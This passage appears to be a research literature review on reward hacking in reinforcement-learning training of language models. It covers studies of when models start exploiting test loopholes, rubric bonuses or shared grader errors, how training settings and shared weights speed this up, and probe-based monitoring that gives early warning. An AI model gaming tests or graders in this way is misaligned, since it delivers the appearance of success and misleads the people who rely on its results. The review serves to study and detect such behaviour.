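Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that exposure alone does not determine when reward hacking starts, so sampling from the model before training is not enough to predict the start. They recorded 325 training runs on programming problems whose tests had a known loophole, and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited it. Some models that initially hacked more often reached onset later than models that hacked less often. Onset could also vary widely for the same starting model, depending on the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of answers per prompt.

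This conflicts with a simple reading of Lyu and colleagues' results, in which patterns with higher exposure tended to be exploited earlier (a rank correlation of −0.84 over 14 cases). One likely reason is that they used the same training settings throughout and compared patterns with one another. They also looked for a rise of five points instead of a majority of answers, so later growth had less influence. Even so, in their runs with two planted patterns, exploitation came earlier than predicted, at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step. Exposure seems to predict the order in which shortcuts are exploited better than it predicts the timing. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) also argues that reward hacking depends on training dynamics as well as on flaws in the reward.

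SimHack simulates these dynamics. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities that the model's answer is correct, a hack or something else. It draws a group of answers, computes their advantages, and updates the probabilities for every prompt, using effects estimated from a few real runs. The researchers fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the onset of hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training set-ups not used in the fitting. The median onset was off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same set-up. The predicted and actual orders of the set-ups had a rank correlation of 0.85.

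Hacking began earlier when training used more answers per prompt, as expected if a rare hack has to appear before training can reinforce it. Starting with easy prompts also led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. This is less obvious, since shortcuts should face more competition from correct answers on easy prompts. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order groups the difficult prompts late in training, when few correct answers compete with shortcuts.

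The sampling rate can also change before any hacking is visible. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for a chosen surface feature, such as certain words or self-praise, to an ordinary judge's score. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight set-ups, starting between step 68 and step 478. For the first 60 steps, they compared the odds of finding the feature in successful answers with the odds in unsuccessful ones. Hacking began early where the odds were about equal, at step 68 in one case, and after step 450 where they were about half as high in successful answers. Training reinforces a feature that accompanies good answers along with the answers themselves, so its sampling rate rises. In the two set-ups without hacking, the feature was rare to begin with, which Wang and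 colleagues think is the reason.

How easily the model could produce a feature also mattered after the model had started using it. Use grew slowly for only one feature, a strict format that the model managed just 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the others. Both patterns are tentative because there were only six cases.

Monitoring a model during training can also give some warning of hacking. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a score from probing the model passed its threshold around step 124, about 40 steps before hacking reached a sustained rate of 25%.

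### How a shortcut spreads from one prompt to another

Exposure adds up rewards over all prompts, but a reward on one prompt also changes the model's answers to the others, because the same weights produce all of them. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, examined this with a small transformer that multiplies single digits. For each of 64 problems, the grader accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer and kept the grader's overall error rate fixed.

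Before training by reward, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. Training lowered this share to 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer, but it ended at 16% when all 64 problems had the same one, though the runs varied widely. With GRPO and groups of eight, the difference was much larger. The share ended 10 percentage points below its starting value when the wrong answers were separate and 66 points above it when all problems had the same one. The number of problems that shared the wrong answer made almost no difference when each problem had its own copy of the transformer, so the effect comes from the shared weights.

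Each problem where a wrong answer is marked correct makes the model more likely to give that answer, and each problem where it is marked incorrect makes the model less likely to give it. The size of each effect is proportional to how often the model gives the answer on that problem. Under simplifying assumptions, the wrong answer becomes more common when the share of problems that reward it is larger than the model's overall pass rate. If a quarter of the problems reward it, it becomes more common at a pass rate of 10% and less common at 40%. The same comparison made hard prompts dangerous, but here it applies between prompts instead of within one group.

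It also shows that the counterpart of a hard example in training by reward is a prompt on which the model tries the shortcut and the grader rejects it. Such prompts did suppress the shortcut here. Fixing a grader's errors therefore helps most where the model makes the same error on many prompts. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors, one aimed at a wrong answer common to all problems and the other at wrong answers specific to each problem. The first left the model 8 points more accurate than the second at one learning rate and 38 points more accurate at a higher one. The learning rate could also determine whether a wrong answer became more or less common overall, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

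Li and colleagues propose this as a reason why studies disagree on whether training by reward amplifies shortcuts or only preserves those the model already had. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on programming tasks with weaker and stricter tests. Li and colleagues read its results as showing that the trained model's wrong programs were ones the original model already wrote. The faults in those tests differed from task to task, whereas in *Countdown-Code* the same hack worked on every task. That hack had been in about 1% of the fine-tuning data, and reinforcement learning amplified it. Nobody has yet measured how far the model's errors overlap with the grader's in either case.

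Studies of the Qwen3 models disagree in a similar way. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning produced less hacking than expected, perhaps because these models tend not to carry a hack over from one programming problem to another. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, hacking did become dominant in Qwen3 models. They tested two loopholes in separate sets of runs, so every problem in a run had the same loophole, whereas EleutherAI's dataset has 26 types of exploit for about 750 problems. If each type works on only some of the problems, the account by Li and colleagues would predict this difference in results, but the two projects also differ in other ways.
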